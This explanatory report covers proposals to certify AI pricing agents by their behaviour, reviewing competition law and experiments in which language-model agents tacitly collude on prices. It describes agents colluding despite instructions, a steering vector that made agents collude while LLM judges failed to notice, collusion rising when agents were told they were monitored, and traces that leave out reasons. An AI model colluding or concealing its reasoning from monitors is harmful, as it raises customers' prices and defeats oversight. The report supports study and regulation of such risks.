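# Certifying AI agents on their behaviour before they make market decisions

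## Why certification has been proposed

Behavioural certification is a proposed rule for AI systems that make market decisions, such as setting prices, on behalf of competing firms. Before a firm could use such a system, the system would have to pass a test in which it competed in a set of simulated markets. An examiner would judge it by the prices it chose there, not by its program code or the reasons it gave for its choices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the fullest recent case for the rule.

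Certification has been proposed to address a gap in competition law. Almost every country prohibits competitors from agreeing to keep prices high, but competitors who reach the same high prices without an agreement mostly do not break the law. There is now some evidence that pricing software can reach such prices on its own.

### Two sellers and two prices

In a simple example, two online shops sell the same book. Each can charge a low or a high price, and each shop's profit depends on both shops' prices. The figures below come from *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018), the article that developed the idea of testing pricing software for collusion.

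| | Shop B charges the low price | Shop B charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges the low price** | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 1 |
| **Shop A charges the high price** | A earns 1, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Suppose both shops charge the low price. If A alone raises its price, it loses customers to B and its profit drops from 2 to 1. B is in the same position, so neither raises its price. This is the competitive price, also called the Nash price after the mathematician John Nash, at which no firm can gain by changing its own price alone. It can be above cost, so competing firms can still earn a profit. If both shops charge the high price instead, they earn 8 between them, the most this market can yield, at their customers' expense. Economists call this the monopoly price because a single owner of both shops would choose it.

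The high price is hard to sustain because a shop that undercuts its rival earns 6 that day instead of 4. If the shops competed only once, both would undercut. But they compete every day, and each can respond to what the other did the day before. Suppose each shop charges the high price as long as both have always done so, and otherwise charges the low one. A shop that undercuts on the first day then earns 6 once and 2 on every day after, for a total of 24 over ten days, compared with 40 if it had kept the high price. Rules that keep prices high while rivals do so and retaliate when one undercuts are called reward and punishment strategies.

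The two owners could agree on that rule over the telephone, which would be explicit collusion. They could also arrive at it without any contact, if each watched the other's website and worked out that the other would respond to a price cut with one of its own. This is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, and the customer pays the same as under explicit collusion.

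Real sellers have more than two prices to choose from, and their customers do not all leave over a few cents. Much of the research on pricing software therefore uses a smoother market, in which the number of units that seller 1 sells is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices, the 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to buyers; if it were smaller, more buyers would switch for a small saving. Each unit costs the seller $1. Riemer and colleagues calculate a competitive price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925. Each seller sells about 47 units a period and earns about $22 at the competitive price, compared with about 36 units and about $34 at the monopoly price. These two prices are the benchmarks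 for the experiments below.

### What competition law punishes

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have interpreted this to require an agreement among competitors to limit competition, which the Supreme Court has described as a "meeting of minds". The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between businesses, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Firms can engage in a concerted practice by knowingly coordinating with one another without concluding a deal, but a firm that merely watches its rivals and adapts to them does not.

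High prices meet neither test. In practice, as Harrington reads the American cases, a plaintiff almost always needs evidence of an overt act of communication. He explains that communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices, but that American courts punish only the communication, so collusion in the economist's sense is lawful.

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described how firms in a market with few sellers might in effect share monopoly power by recognising their common interests, and called the process "not in itself unlawful". Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, had given the reason five years earlier in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*. He did not think such pricing desirable, but wrote that courts leave it alone because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable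 remedy" for it. A judge can order two firms to stop meeting, but can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how competitors will react, because any sensible seller does so.

Collusion can also be hard to prove from prices alone. If two petrol stations on the same road raise their prices by the same amount on the same morning, they may both be responding to a higher wholesale price, as competitors would, or one may have raised its price as an invitation that the other accepted. The difference lies in the managers' reasons, which no court can inspect directly.

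Riemer and colleagues put more weight on how difficult tacit collusion is for people. It is unstable and prone to error, since there are many possible high prices and no easy way to settle on one without talking. On their account, the law could tolerate tacit collusion because it seldom lasted. If software makes tacit collusion easy, this argument is weaker because tolerating collusion becomes more harmful, but Breyer's argument still holds because a judge still has no workable order to give.

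### When software sets the price

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions on a firm's behalf. The agents that matter most for the current proposal are language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and then train further to follow instructions. The prompt is the instructions and data that a user gives the model. For example, a firm might state its costs, list recent prices and sales, and ask for tomorrow's price. Many newer models write out some working before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

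Harrington wrote about programs that learn prices by trial and error, before language models could set prices, but his legal analysis applies to them too. He imagined two managers who each buy pricing software without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has bought it. After some months of experimentation, the two programs settle at high prices, which pleases both managers. The managers have not communicated and neither foresaw this, so there is no meeting of minds between them.

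Harrington thought a court would be unlikely to accept that the programs themselves had one. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can manipulate symbols according to rules without understanding them. Someone who rejects that argument would still have to show that each program understood that the other was keeping its price high because it expected the same in return. The US Department of Justice reached a similar practical conclusion in a 2017 note that Harrington quotes: firms that independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to incur liability, even if interdependent pricing becomes more likely as a result.

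Some lawyers disagreed at the time, arguing that software is always the product of its programmers, who can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington replied that the courts define compliance as not communicating, so a program that coordinates through its prices alone already complies.

He assumed in his article that software could learn to collude. He supported this assumption with simulations of very simple markets, but wrote that nobody knew whether it could happen in a real one. Evidence from a laboratory and from petrol stations has since made the worry more concrete.

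### Language models in a simulated market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in the two-seller market described above. Earlier experiments had used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs a long and costly training period before it prices sensibly, so it was doubtful that firms would ever use such programs. A language model needs no such training period. Fish and colleagues began with OpenAI's GPT-4 and have since extended the study, most recently in an August 2026 version.

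Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each firm's agent received its cost per unit, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own past sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote some reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents did not have the demand formula and were not told that the competitor was a computer. Only prices passed between them.

The researchers compared two prompts. Both made maximising the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority. One repeated this point and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and noted that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

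Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs with each prompt, prices settled above the competitive level. They averaged $1.689 with the undercutting prompt, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They were higher with the prompt that emphasised profit, a difference explained by a few sentences of innocent-looking instructions. With that prompt, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would.

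The result has held up under several changes. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two firms used different prompts (in that case the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more). Fish and colleagues also told the agents that profit now is preferable to profit later, which in theory should weaken collusion because future punishment matters less. The average price in 12 runs was $1.685, practically the same as before. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average was $1.79, about 70 per cent of the way to the monopoly price.

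It is harder to say why the prices stay high. Some of the agents' notes mention price wars, nearly always as something to avoid, and Fish and colleagues found that such notes have a modest effect on the price. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 of these trials, the price rose by an average of 3.9 cents, or about 5 per cent of the monopolist's mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

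The agents also tended to follow each other's prices, as a reward and punishment strategy would require. With the profit-focused prompt, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the other prompt, the effect was about a fifth as large. This is rather mild retaliation, and the evidence that prices were high is much stronger than the evidence for what kept them high.

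The researchers acknowledge that the market is also simple, with two sellers in the main experiments, a single demand formula and a fixed number of periods. Riemer and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that simplicity probably works against collusion, because real markets have stable sets of competitors and predictable seasons that help firms coordinate. That is true of some features of real markets, but others hinder collusion. Harrington notes, for instance, that when online sellers tailor prices to individual customers, rivals find it harder to see what a firm is charging, and so harder to collude.

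### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence is scarce because firms rarely announce that they use software to set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, addressed this problem by studying Germany, where petrol stations must disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software was not a language model, and its developers say little about how it works.

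The researchers looked for signs of the software in each station's behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil and in the local weather. For each station, the team found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

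Stations that buy software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for encouragement from headquarters, and estimated the effect of the adoption that this encouragement explained. Margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost, rose by roughly 15 per cent.

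Among stations that adopted the software, Assad and colleagues found an increase in margins only at those with competitors. Better software might raise margins without harming competition, for example by predicting demand more accurately, but if that were the whole explanation, stations with no local competitor should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins went up only where every station had adopted the software, and there they were almost 40 per cent higher than in similar markets with no adopters. Where all had adopted it, stations also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase.

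One would expect this pattern from collusion, and it is hard to explain by better forecasting. It does not prove that independent programs learned to collude. The researchers inferred adoption rather than observed it, and they could not see whether the stations in a market used the same supplier. A supplier that serves several competitors could coordinate their prices centrally, which is a different problem that existing law is better able to address. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies concerned.

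### From a test of liability to a licence

Harrington saw that a program's pricing strategy can in principle be inspected, unlike a strategy in a manager's head, so Breyer's missing remedy might become available. Harrington proposed that the law prohibit outright any pricing algorithm with properties that support prices above the competitive level. An investigator could establish a violation by reading the code or, if the program was too complex to read, by feeding it data on costs, demand and rivals' prices and observing the prices it set.

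He outlined a research programme to find out which properties to prohibit. Researchers would first build simulated markets in which learning programs sometimes collude and sometimes compete (the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke had already called such a simulation a "collusion incubator"). They would then look for properties that appear in the colluding programs but not in the competing ones. Finally, they would rerun the markets with those properties ruled out, to check that high prices became rarer and ordinary competition did not suffer.

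Harrington's test already contains most of what a certificate needs, but it was designed to establish liability. A firm could deploy any program, and the authorities would examine it if they later became suspicious. Clark and Ershov suggested that authorities might also run algorithms of concern through simulated scenarios in advance, and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut with retaliation designed to keep prices high. This would complement later investigations.

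Riemer and colleagues go further and propose reversing the burden of proof for reasoning agents, which are language models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. In their experiments, such agents priced above the competitive level even when instructed not to collude, and the traces gave no reliable sign of it. Because neither the firm's instructions nor the agent's written reasoning can serve as evidence of intent, they want regulators to assume that these agents will collude. A firm that wants to use one would have to show that the agent competes, based on its behaviour in situations like those it will face.

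Riemer and colleagues reject the objection that certification holds programs to a stricter standard than executives, who may watch a rival's prices and respond to them even if prices rise as a result. They call the comparison a category error. Courts tolerated tacit collusion, they argue, only because it was unavoidable or impossible to verify, not because it was harmless, and the tolerance should end where those conditions end. The argument is strongest where a test can supply the missing verification. In a simulated market, the examiner can calculate exactly how far a price lies above the competitive one, because the examiner wrote the demand formula, which nobody knows in a real market.

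Testing each agent's behaviour is easier to defend than presuming that every reasoning agent will collude. Fish and colleagues found that the same model could earn its owners nearly the full monopoly profit or much less, depending on a few lines in the prompt. This is a good reason to test each agent together with its instructions. The finding is weaker evidence about agents in markets that nobody has simulated yet, where a presumption of collusion would rest on analogy.

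Critics may also think the requirement premature and prefer to let firms deploy agents while authorities monitor the results. Riemer and colleagues answer that monitoring requires an observable violation, and an agent that colludes tacitly leaves no evidence except high prices. They say that designing a full certification is "beyond our scope", but they set out principles for one. The test scenarios should stay off the public internet and change often, and the examiner should measure the prices and profits that an agent achieves against a varied set of rivals. A pass should require sensible pricing near the competitive level, and it should lapse if the firm alters the prompt or the model. They do not specify which markets to test, how many runs to use, or how close to the competitive price an agent must be.

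## Choosing what to examine: code, instructions, reasoning or behaviour

An examiner who wants to know how an AI agent will set prices can look at its program code, its owner's instructions, the reasoning it writes before it answers, or the prices it charges. Reading the code, instructions or reasoning would take less work than watching prices, which requires first building a market for the agent to compete in. Riemer and colleagues argue for certification largely because they think such reading does not reveal how an agent will set prices. Their experiments, and others from 2026, only partly support this view.

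### Reading a program and running it

Harrington distinguishes static testing, in which an examiner reads a program's code without running it, from dynamic testing, in which the examiner runs the program on chosen inputs and records the resulting prices.

Static testing can work for Q-learning programs, which learn prices by trial and error. Such a program keeps a table of numerical estimates of how well each possible price performs in each market situation, and adjusts each estimate based on the resulting profit. To set a price, it looks up the current situation and picks the price with the highest estimate. Anyone who has the table can therefore write out the program's whole pricing rule.

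Suppose two shops can each charge a low or a high price, and their programs take account only of yesterday's prices. There are then four possible situations, and a pricing rule is a list of four prices. Here are three such rules:

| Yesterday's prices | Always low | Match the rival | Never forgive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own low, rival's low | Low | Low | Low |
| Own low, rival's high | Low | High | Low |
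| Own high, rival's low | Low | Low | Low |
| Own high, rival's high | Low | High | High |

A program with the "always low" rule competes. The other two rules punish a rival for a low price. An examiner could see this in the table, because today's price depends on what the rival charged yesterday. In a market this simple, Harrington would prohibit any rule with that dependence. He does not suggest the same ban for real markets, where a seller may need its rivals' prices to estimate its own demand.

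He reports that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated this two-price market by running pairs of Q-learning programs 1,000 times for a million periods each. All the programs started with competitive rules. About 18 per cent of the outcomes were competitive, with the low price in every situation, and more than half involved some form of collusive rule.

The table grows quickly with the number of prices and situations, and many learning programs use neural networks instead of a table. These networks calculate a price in so many steps that reading the calculations explains nothing. Harrington concluded that static testing was unlikely to work in practice. His conclusion applies more strongly to language models, which are very large neural networks. A model's files contain billions of numbers, none of which is a rule for responding to a rival's price cut.

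The remaining option is dynamic testing, in which an examiner could hold cost and demand fixed, change only the rival's price, and watch how the program responds. Harrington discusses two difficulties with this, both from an article on algorithms and the law by Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, although a representative sample may be enough if the examiner cares only about responses to rivals. A learning program also changes as it learns, so the rule an examiner tests today may differ from the one that set last year's prices.

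Language models make the problem of change easier to handle. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it sets prices, and only the text it receives changes, namely the price history and any notes it has kept. An examiner who has saved that text can return the agent to any earlier day and ask it for a price as many times as necessary. Fish and colleagues did this when they replaced agents' notes with a sentence about price wars, and Riemer and colleagues did it to build the steering vector described below. The method fails if the developer has since updated the model and no longer offers the old version.

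### Reading the firm's instructions

An investigator would probably start with the prompt, because it is the closest thing to a written statement of what the firm wanted its agent to do. Riemer and colleagues tested how much a prompt reveals by running the two-seller market described earlier with different instructions.

Both sellers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training an existing model on the output of its much larger R1. The agents saw the same kind of market data as those in the study by Fish and colleagues, but kept no notes. The price history started within 5 cents of the competitive price, so any collusion had to develop during the run. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the researchers repeated every condition with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements in a run.

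Their main measure is profit gain, which places the sellers' average profit on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level.

| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Profit gain | Units sold per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 | 43.5 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | $1.660 | 0.323 | 43.4 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.782 | 0.611 | 41.5 |
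| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 | 34.8 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.013 | 28.8 |
| Maximise demand | $1.839 | 0.032 | 35.9 |
| *Competitive benchmark* | $1.473 | 0 | 47.1 |
| *Monopoly benchmark* | $1.925 | 1 | 36.5 |

A firm has little need to order its agents to collude, because the plain instruction to maximise profit already produced a profit gain of 0.442. An order to collude raised profits, but it would be damning evidence against the firm that wrote it. The hint to cooperate, which warned that undercutting could start a price war, would also look suspicious to an investigator, and agents given it earned slightly less than those given the plain instruction.

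When instructed to avoid collusion, the agents earned less but charged more, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. Two sellers who both kept their price at $1.90 would have earned about $33.70 each per period, almost the full monopoly profit. These agents averaged $24.44, so their prices must have varied a lot, either within runs or between them. The results are also imprecise, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the profit gain runs from about −0.10 to 0.47, which includes both full competition and the result with the plain prompt.

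Riemer and colleagues say that the extra instructions made the model less rational, and they also interpret the results as evidence of a bias towards collusion that prompts cannot remove. Some of their other results suggest that the model was bad at the task. An agent can maximise demand by charging a low price, yet agents told to maximise demand charged $1.839 and sold fewer units than agents told to maximise profit. In a version with a single seller, where collusion was impossible, the model earned an average of $48.70 per period when told to maximise profit and $59.77 when told to maximise demand. Because the model earned more when it was told to pursue a goal other than profit, its results are weak evidence of what prompts can do in general.

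The researchers repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more capable model. With the plain profit prompt, its profit gain was 0.202 and its average price was $1.554. When they added the instruction to avoid collusion, the profit gain fell to 0.000 and the price to $1.474, a tenth of a cent from the competitive price. Adding the cartel definition or a warning about penalties made no further difference.

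The one-sentence instruction worked strikingly well, but the test's design may exaggerate its effect. The price history opened close to the competitive price, so an agent that responded to the instruction by leaving its price unchanged would have scored just as well. A harder test would start the agents at a high price and see whether the same instruction led them to lower it.

Two other studies from 2026 found that warnings lower prices, but by very different amounts. In one of them, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning in the prompt reduced the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but left them above the competitive level. Changing the agents' payoffs to include the damages a colluding firm might expect to pay brought prices close to that level.

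In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Two agents asked to value future profits priced 57 per cent above the competitive level. With an instruction to avoid collusion, they priced 29 per cent below it, at about $1.04 for a product that cost $1 to make. Customers benefit while such low prices last, but no firm would keep an agent that gave up nearly all its profit.

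The slides for *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describe collusion as the default for DeepSeek-R1 and similar reasoning models, whatever prompt they receive. This is defensible for the small model in the main experiments, but the GPT-5.4 results in the paper's appendix are a clear exception, so the claim that prompts fail does not hold for stronger models as a group.

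Agents cannot be certified by their prompts, because an examiner cannot tell from an instruction how a model will set prices without running it. Similar instructions led one model to raise its prices, another to lower them somewhat, a third to price competitively and a fourth to sell almost at cost. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction, and that authorities may be unable to verify that they have done so.

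### Steering the agent and reading its reasoning

A reasoning trace seems to offer a readable account of why the agent chose its price, which static testing cannot provide. Riemer and colleagues tested how far an examiner could rely on that account. They altered their DeepSeek agents to price more or less collusively, then checked whether other language models could tell the difference from the traces.

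They made the alteration with a steering vector. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The DeepSeek model processes each token through 28 layers, and its working state at each layer is a list of 3,584 numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards one kind of behaviour.

To build the vector, the researchers first ran ten games with the plain profit prompt. From every period of every game, they then ran ten continuations, each ten periods long, and used the average profit gain to measure where the market was heading. They picked the 50 periods with the largest shifts towards collusion and the 50 with the largest shifts towards competition. They left out the first two rounds, which had an outsized effect on later rounds.

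They then fed the agent's reasoning from each chosen period back through the model and recorded the activations for every token of that reasoning. Averaging over the tokens turned each period into a single list of 3,584 numbers, h. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups:

v = average of h over the collusive periods − average of h over the competitive periods

The researchers scaled v to a length of 1 so that they could control the strength of the push with a single number, m. In new games, they changed the activations as the model wrote each token:

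new activations = old activations + m × v

A positive m pushes the agent towards collusion and a negative m towards competition. The method worked best at layer 18, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers gave each trace to an unsteered copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, asked whether the agent was colluding, and recorded the probability that the next word would be "Yes". They later repeated the check with a panel of seven judges, including this model and some much larger ones, and also asked each judge for a score from 1 to 10. The last column below gives the scores from one panel member, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

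| Steering strength (m) | Average price | Profit gain | Judged probability of collusion | Llama's collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% | 7.60 |
| −35 | $1.506 | 0.045 | 33.6% | 6.91 |
| 0 | $1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 6.21 |
| +35 | $1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% | 4.40 |
| +50 | $1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% | 3.22 |

Steering moved the agents from almost perfect competition to more than three-quarters of the monopoly gain, while the judged probability of collusion stayed between 32 and 34 per cent. Across the whole panel, the correlation between steering strength and the judged probability was 0.025, practically zero. The correlation between steering strength and the scores was −0.277, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Riemer and colleagues conclude that steering changes what the agent does without changing the meaning of what it writes, so reading traces is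 not enough to detect collusion.

### What the judges picked up

The judges' individual scores do not fit the claim that the meaning stayed the same. As the agents became more collusive, the scores from Llama and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell at every step, from 7.60 to 3.22 and from 4.66 to 2.68 respectively. Six of the seven judges gave lower collusion scores at the most collusive setting than at the most competitive one. Pooling the scores obscures this pattern because some judges give much higher scores than others whatever they read.

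The reasoning did change, then, and several judges noticed but drew the wrong conclusion. They may have mistaken talk of matching a competitor's price for a sign of collusion. One high-scoring trace contains a remark of this kind. But two sellers near the competitive price also match each other closely, so their reasoning may contain just as much of this talk. A regulator who relied on these judges would have investigated the competitive agents and left the collusive ones alone. This supports the warning against relying on traces, though a better reader might still have interpreted the same text correctly.

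The judging model also estimated how likely it was that the reasoning favoured a price increase. That estimate rose with steering (correlation 0.771, p = 0.042), but only from 49.5 per cent at the most competitive setting to 54.4 per cent at the most collusive. The researchers calculated a dozen correlations between steering and the text at four layers, so this one may be a coincidence. The lack of a correlation between steering and judged collusion is also uncertain, because both results rest on only seven steering strengths, and with so few points even a fairly strong relationship can fail to reach significance.

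Judges can recognise collusion when an agent has been ordered to collude. Under that prompt, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average score rose from 3.42 to 6.35 and its probability from 34 to 42 per cent, but the agents may have repeated the order in their reasoning. Averages may understate what a reader could find, because each figure summarises about 12,000 traces, many of them thousands of tokens long, and an investigator needs only a few revealing passages. The researchers spot-checked the judges' work but considered a full human reading too expensive.

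A more basic limitation is that the researchers created the gap by altering the model's activations, which does not happen in ordinary use. The experiment shows that someone with access to a model's internals could make it collude without alarming these judges. This matters for open models, which any firm can download and modify. The experiment is much less informative about whether an unaltered agent's reasoning would mislead a reader, though there is slight evidence that it might. When the researchers told agents with the cooperative hint that their thoughts would be monitored, profit gain rose from 0.323 to 0.621 while the judged probability of collusion stayed at 36 per cent.

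### Traces from unaltered agents

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared reasoning with behaviour in nine unsteered models to see whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched what drove the agent's prices. They asked each model to reason step by step and then set a price, over 300 rounds of the same kind of market.

One study checked an agent's stated reasoning in two ways. For structure, it extracted the causes and effects that the agent described, such as a competitor's price affecting the agent's own profit, and compared them with the statistical relationships in the market data. For intent, it used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared the labels with the agent's pricing. Pricing below the rival's previous price counted as competitive, and pricing above it counted as cooperative.

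With two sellers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, with a profit gain of 0.978. Its structural score was the second lowest of the nine models, but its stated intent closely matched its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest structural score and still reached a profit gain of 0.561. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between structural faithfulness and collusion, and concluded that monitoring the reasoning cannot be a safeguard by itself.

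Lee and Park's results support monitoring more than this suggests. Whether collusive models are less faithful is separate from whether a reader can catch them, since a model that openly plans to cooperate is both faithful and easy to catch. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified coordination by the Claude models from the models' reasoning alone. The six open models never used cooperative language, and five of them priced below the competitive level. The sixth, Mistral 7B, priced somewhat above it and would have escaped notice.

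The intent measure is also rough. It would count two sellers that both stayed at the monopoly price as neutral, because neither would be charging more than the other.

Keppo and colleagues found similarly open reasoning in a larger relative of the DeepSeek model that Riemer's team steered. In one run, the agent mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in fewer than 345 rounds, and the two sellers settled well above the competitive price. The same model also wrote that it aimed to "foster cooperation and long-term profitability for both sellers" when its rival was a Q-learning program that did not respond to such signals, but prices then ended only about 2 per cent above the competitive level. Even a candid trace shows only what the agent is trying to do, and the market price also depends on the rival.

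A trace that doesn't mention cooperation is harder to interpret. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested whether models mention hints that researchers have inserted into a question. When models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20 per cent. If pricing agents leave out their reasons as often, such a trace is weak evidence of competition. Some developers also supply only a summary of the trace, so an examiner sees even less of the reasoning.

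Even an explicit plan to avoid a price war in an agent's reasoning trace does not establish an agreement between firms. Cooperative language in a trace is a good reason to test the agent more closely, but its absence does not justify skipping the test.

### Watching what the agent does

The slides for *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* present behavioural certification as the only remaining solution because traces cannot be interpreted and, they conclude, no other way of looking inside these agents will work. That conclusion does not follow from the problem with traces. The study's own steering vector came from the model's activations and gave strong control over its prices, so activations evidently contain usable information. However, nobody has yet used them to identify collusive agents reliably, and examining behaviour has advantages even if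 other methods work.

Customers pay the same price whatever reasoning produced it. Keppo and colleagues make this point about people as well, arguing that nobody can verify how executives arrive at a high price and that enforcement targets their conduct instead. A behavioural test also captures interactions between a model and its prompt that examining each separately would miss. For example, two models reacted in opposite ways to an instruction not to collude.

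Testing can also reveal responses that ordinary market records do not contain. If two agents have kept their prices high for a year and neither has undercut the other, their sales data cannot show what would happen if one did. In a simulation, the examiner can cut one seller's price and observe how the other responds. That response matters because Harrington defines collusion by how firms reward and punish each other's prices, not by high prices as such. Lee and Park also recommend testing hypothetical moves by a competitor, but to check whether an agent's stated reasoning still holds when the market changes.

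Examiners still have to interpret the behaviour they observe. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, agents steered strongly towards competition had a profit gain of 0.013, the same as agents whose prompt defined a cartel and told them to avoid collusion. The steered agents charged an average of $1.49, close to the competitive price, while the others charged $2.07, more than a monopolist would. An examiner would pass both groups on profits alone, but on prices alone would accuse the second group of collusion, even though those agents may just have been pricing badly.

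## Deciding what counts as a collusive result

An examiner needs a definition of collusion to judge an agent's prices by. Researchers have proposed judging an agent by the prices and profits it reaches, by how it responds when a rival cuts its price, or by the preferences it reveals in simple games. The same agent can pass on one measure and fail on another. The best measure depends partly on whether the aim is to protect customers or to punish firms.

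### Prices and profits

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported the profits of Q-learning programs on a scale that later studies have adopted, including *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. This is the profit gain used above, and its formula is:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

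In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, two agents told to maximise profit earned an average of $27.36 each per period. Sellers charging the competitive price would have earned $22.30 each, and sellers charging the monopoly price $33.75. The profit gain is therefore

(27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30) = 5.06 ÷ 11.45 = 0.44

The agents made 44 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them, which is 0.44 on a scale from 0 (none of the extra profit) to 1 (all of it). The scale is the same in any market, so an examiner can compare an agent that sells books with one that sells fuel.

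The measure has a serious flaw, because profit falls once prices rise above the monopoly level. With the demand formula in these experiments, two sellers who both charged $2.35 would each earn about $22.30, the same as at the competitive price of $1.473. Their profit gain would be zero, even though each would sell about 17 units instead of 47.

Some of the agents that Riemer and colleagues tested came close to this. The table below also shows their average prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses this scale instead of profit gain.

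| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Units sold per seller | Profit gain | Price scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 43.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 28.8 | 0.01 | 1.32 |
| Maximise profit, stated as algebra | $2.829 | 5.1 | −1.31 | 3.00 |
| Minimise the market price | $1.318 | 48.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

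The two scales give almost the same result for the plain instruction. They give opposite results for the agents that received a definition of a cartel, because those agents charged more than the monopoly price but earned almost competitive profits.

The algebra version gave a more extreme result. Riemer and colleagues replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters and told the agents that the price variable could not exceed 2.89. The agents set it close to that limit and sold almost nothing. An examiner who checked only for low profits would have passed them.

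Profit gain can also make a competitive agent look collusive. Suppose an agent charges the competitive price of $1.473 while its rival charges $1.925. The agent takes most of the customers and earns about $36.80, more than it would earn by colluding perfectly. Its profit gain, calculated from its own profit alone, is 1.27. The agent earns this profit by undercutting a rival that charges too much, contrary to Riemer and colleagues' claim that sellers can only earn more than the competitive profit by colluding. Averaging over both sellers reduces the profit gain to about 0.17, which is still above zero.

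Which prices are available also affects the score. The programs in the study by Calvano and colleagues could choose from only 15 prices, none of which was the competitive price. Two programs that both charged the nearest price above it would have had a profit gain of about 0.12 without colluding.

Because profits can be low when prices are high, Riemer and colleagues require an agent to price sensibly near the competitive level to pass. They also reject any method that prevents collusion by making the agent worse at pricing. This is reasonable, because customers gain nothing from an incompetent agent that overcharges them. A firm would also want to repair such an agent, and the earlier test results would be weak evidence of how the repaired version sets prices.

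A price requirement would also exclude agents that charge too little, such as those told to minimise the market price. Setting the pass mark means deciding how near an agent's price must be to the required one.

### How an agent responds to a price cut

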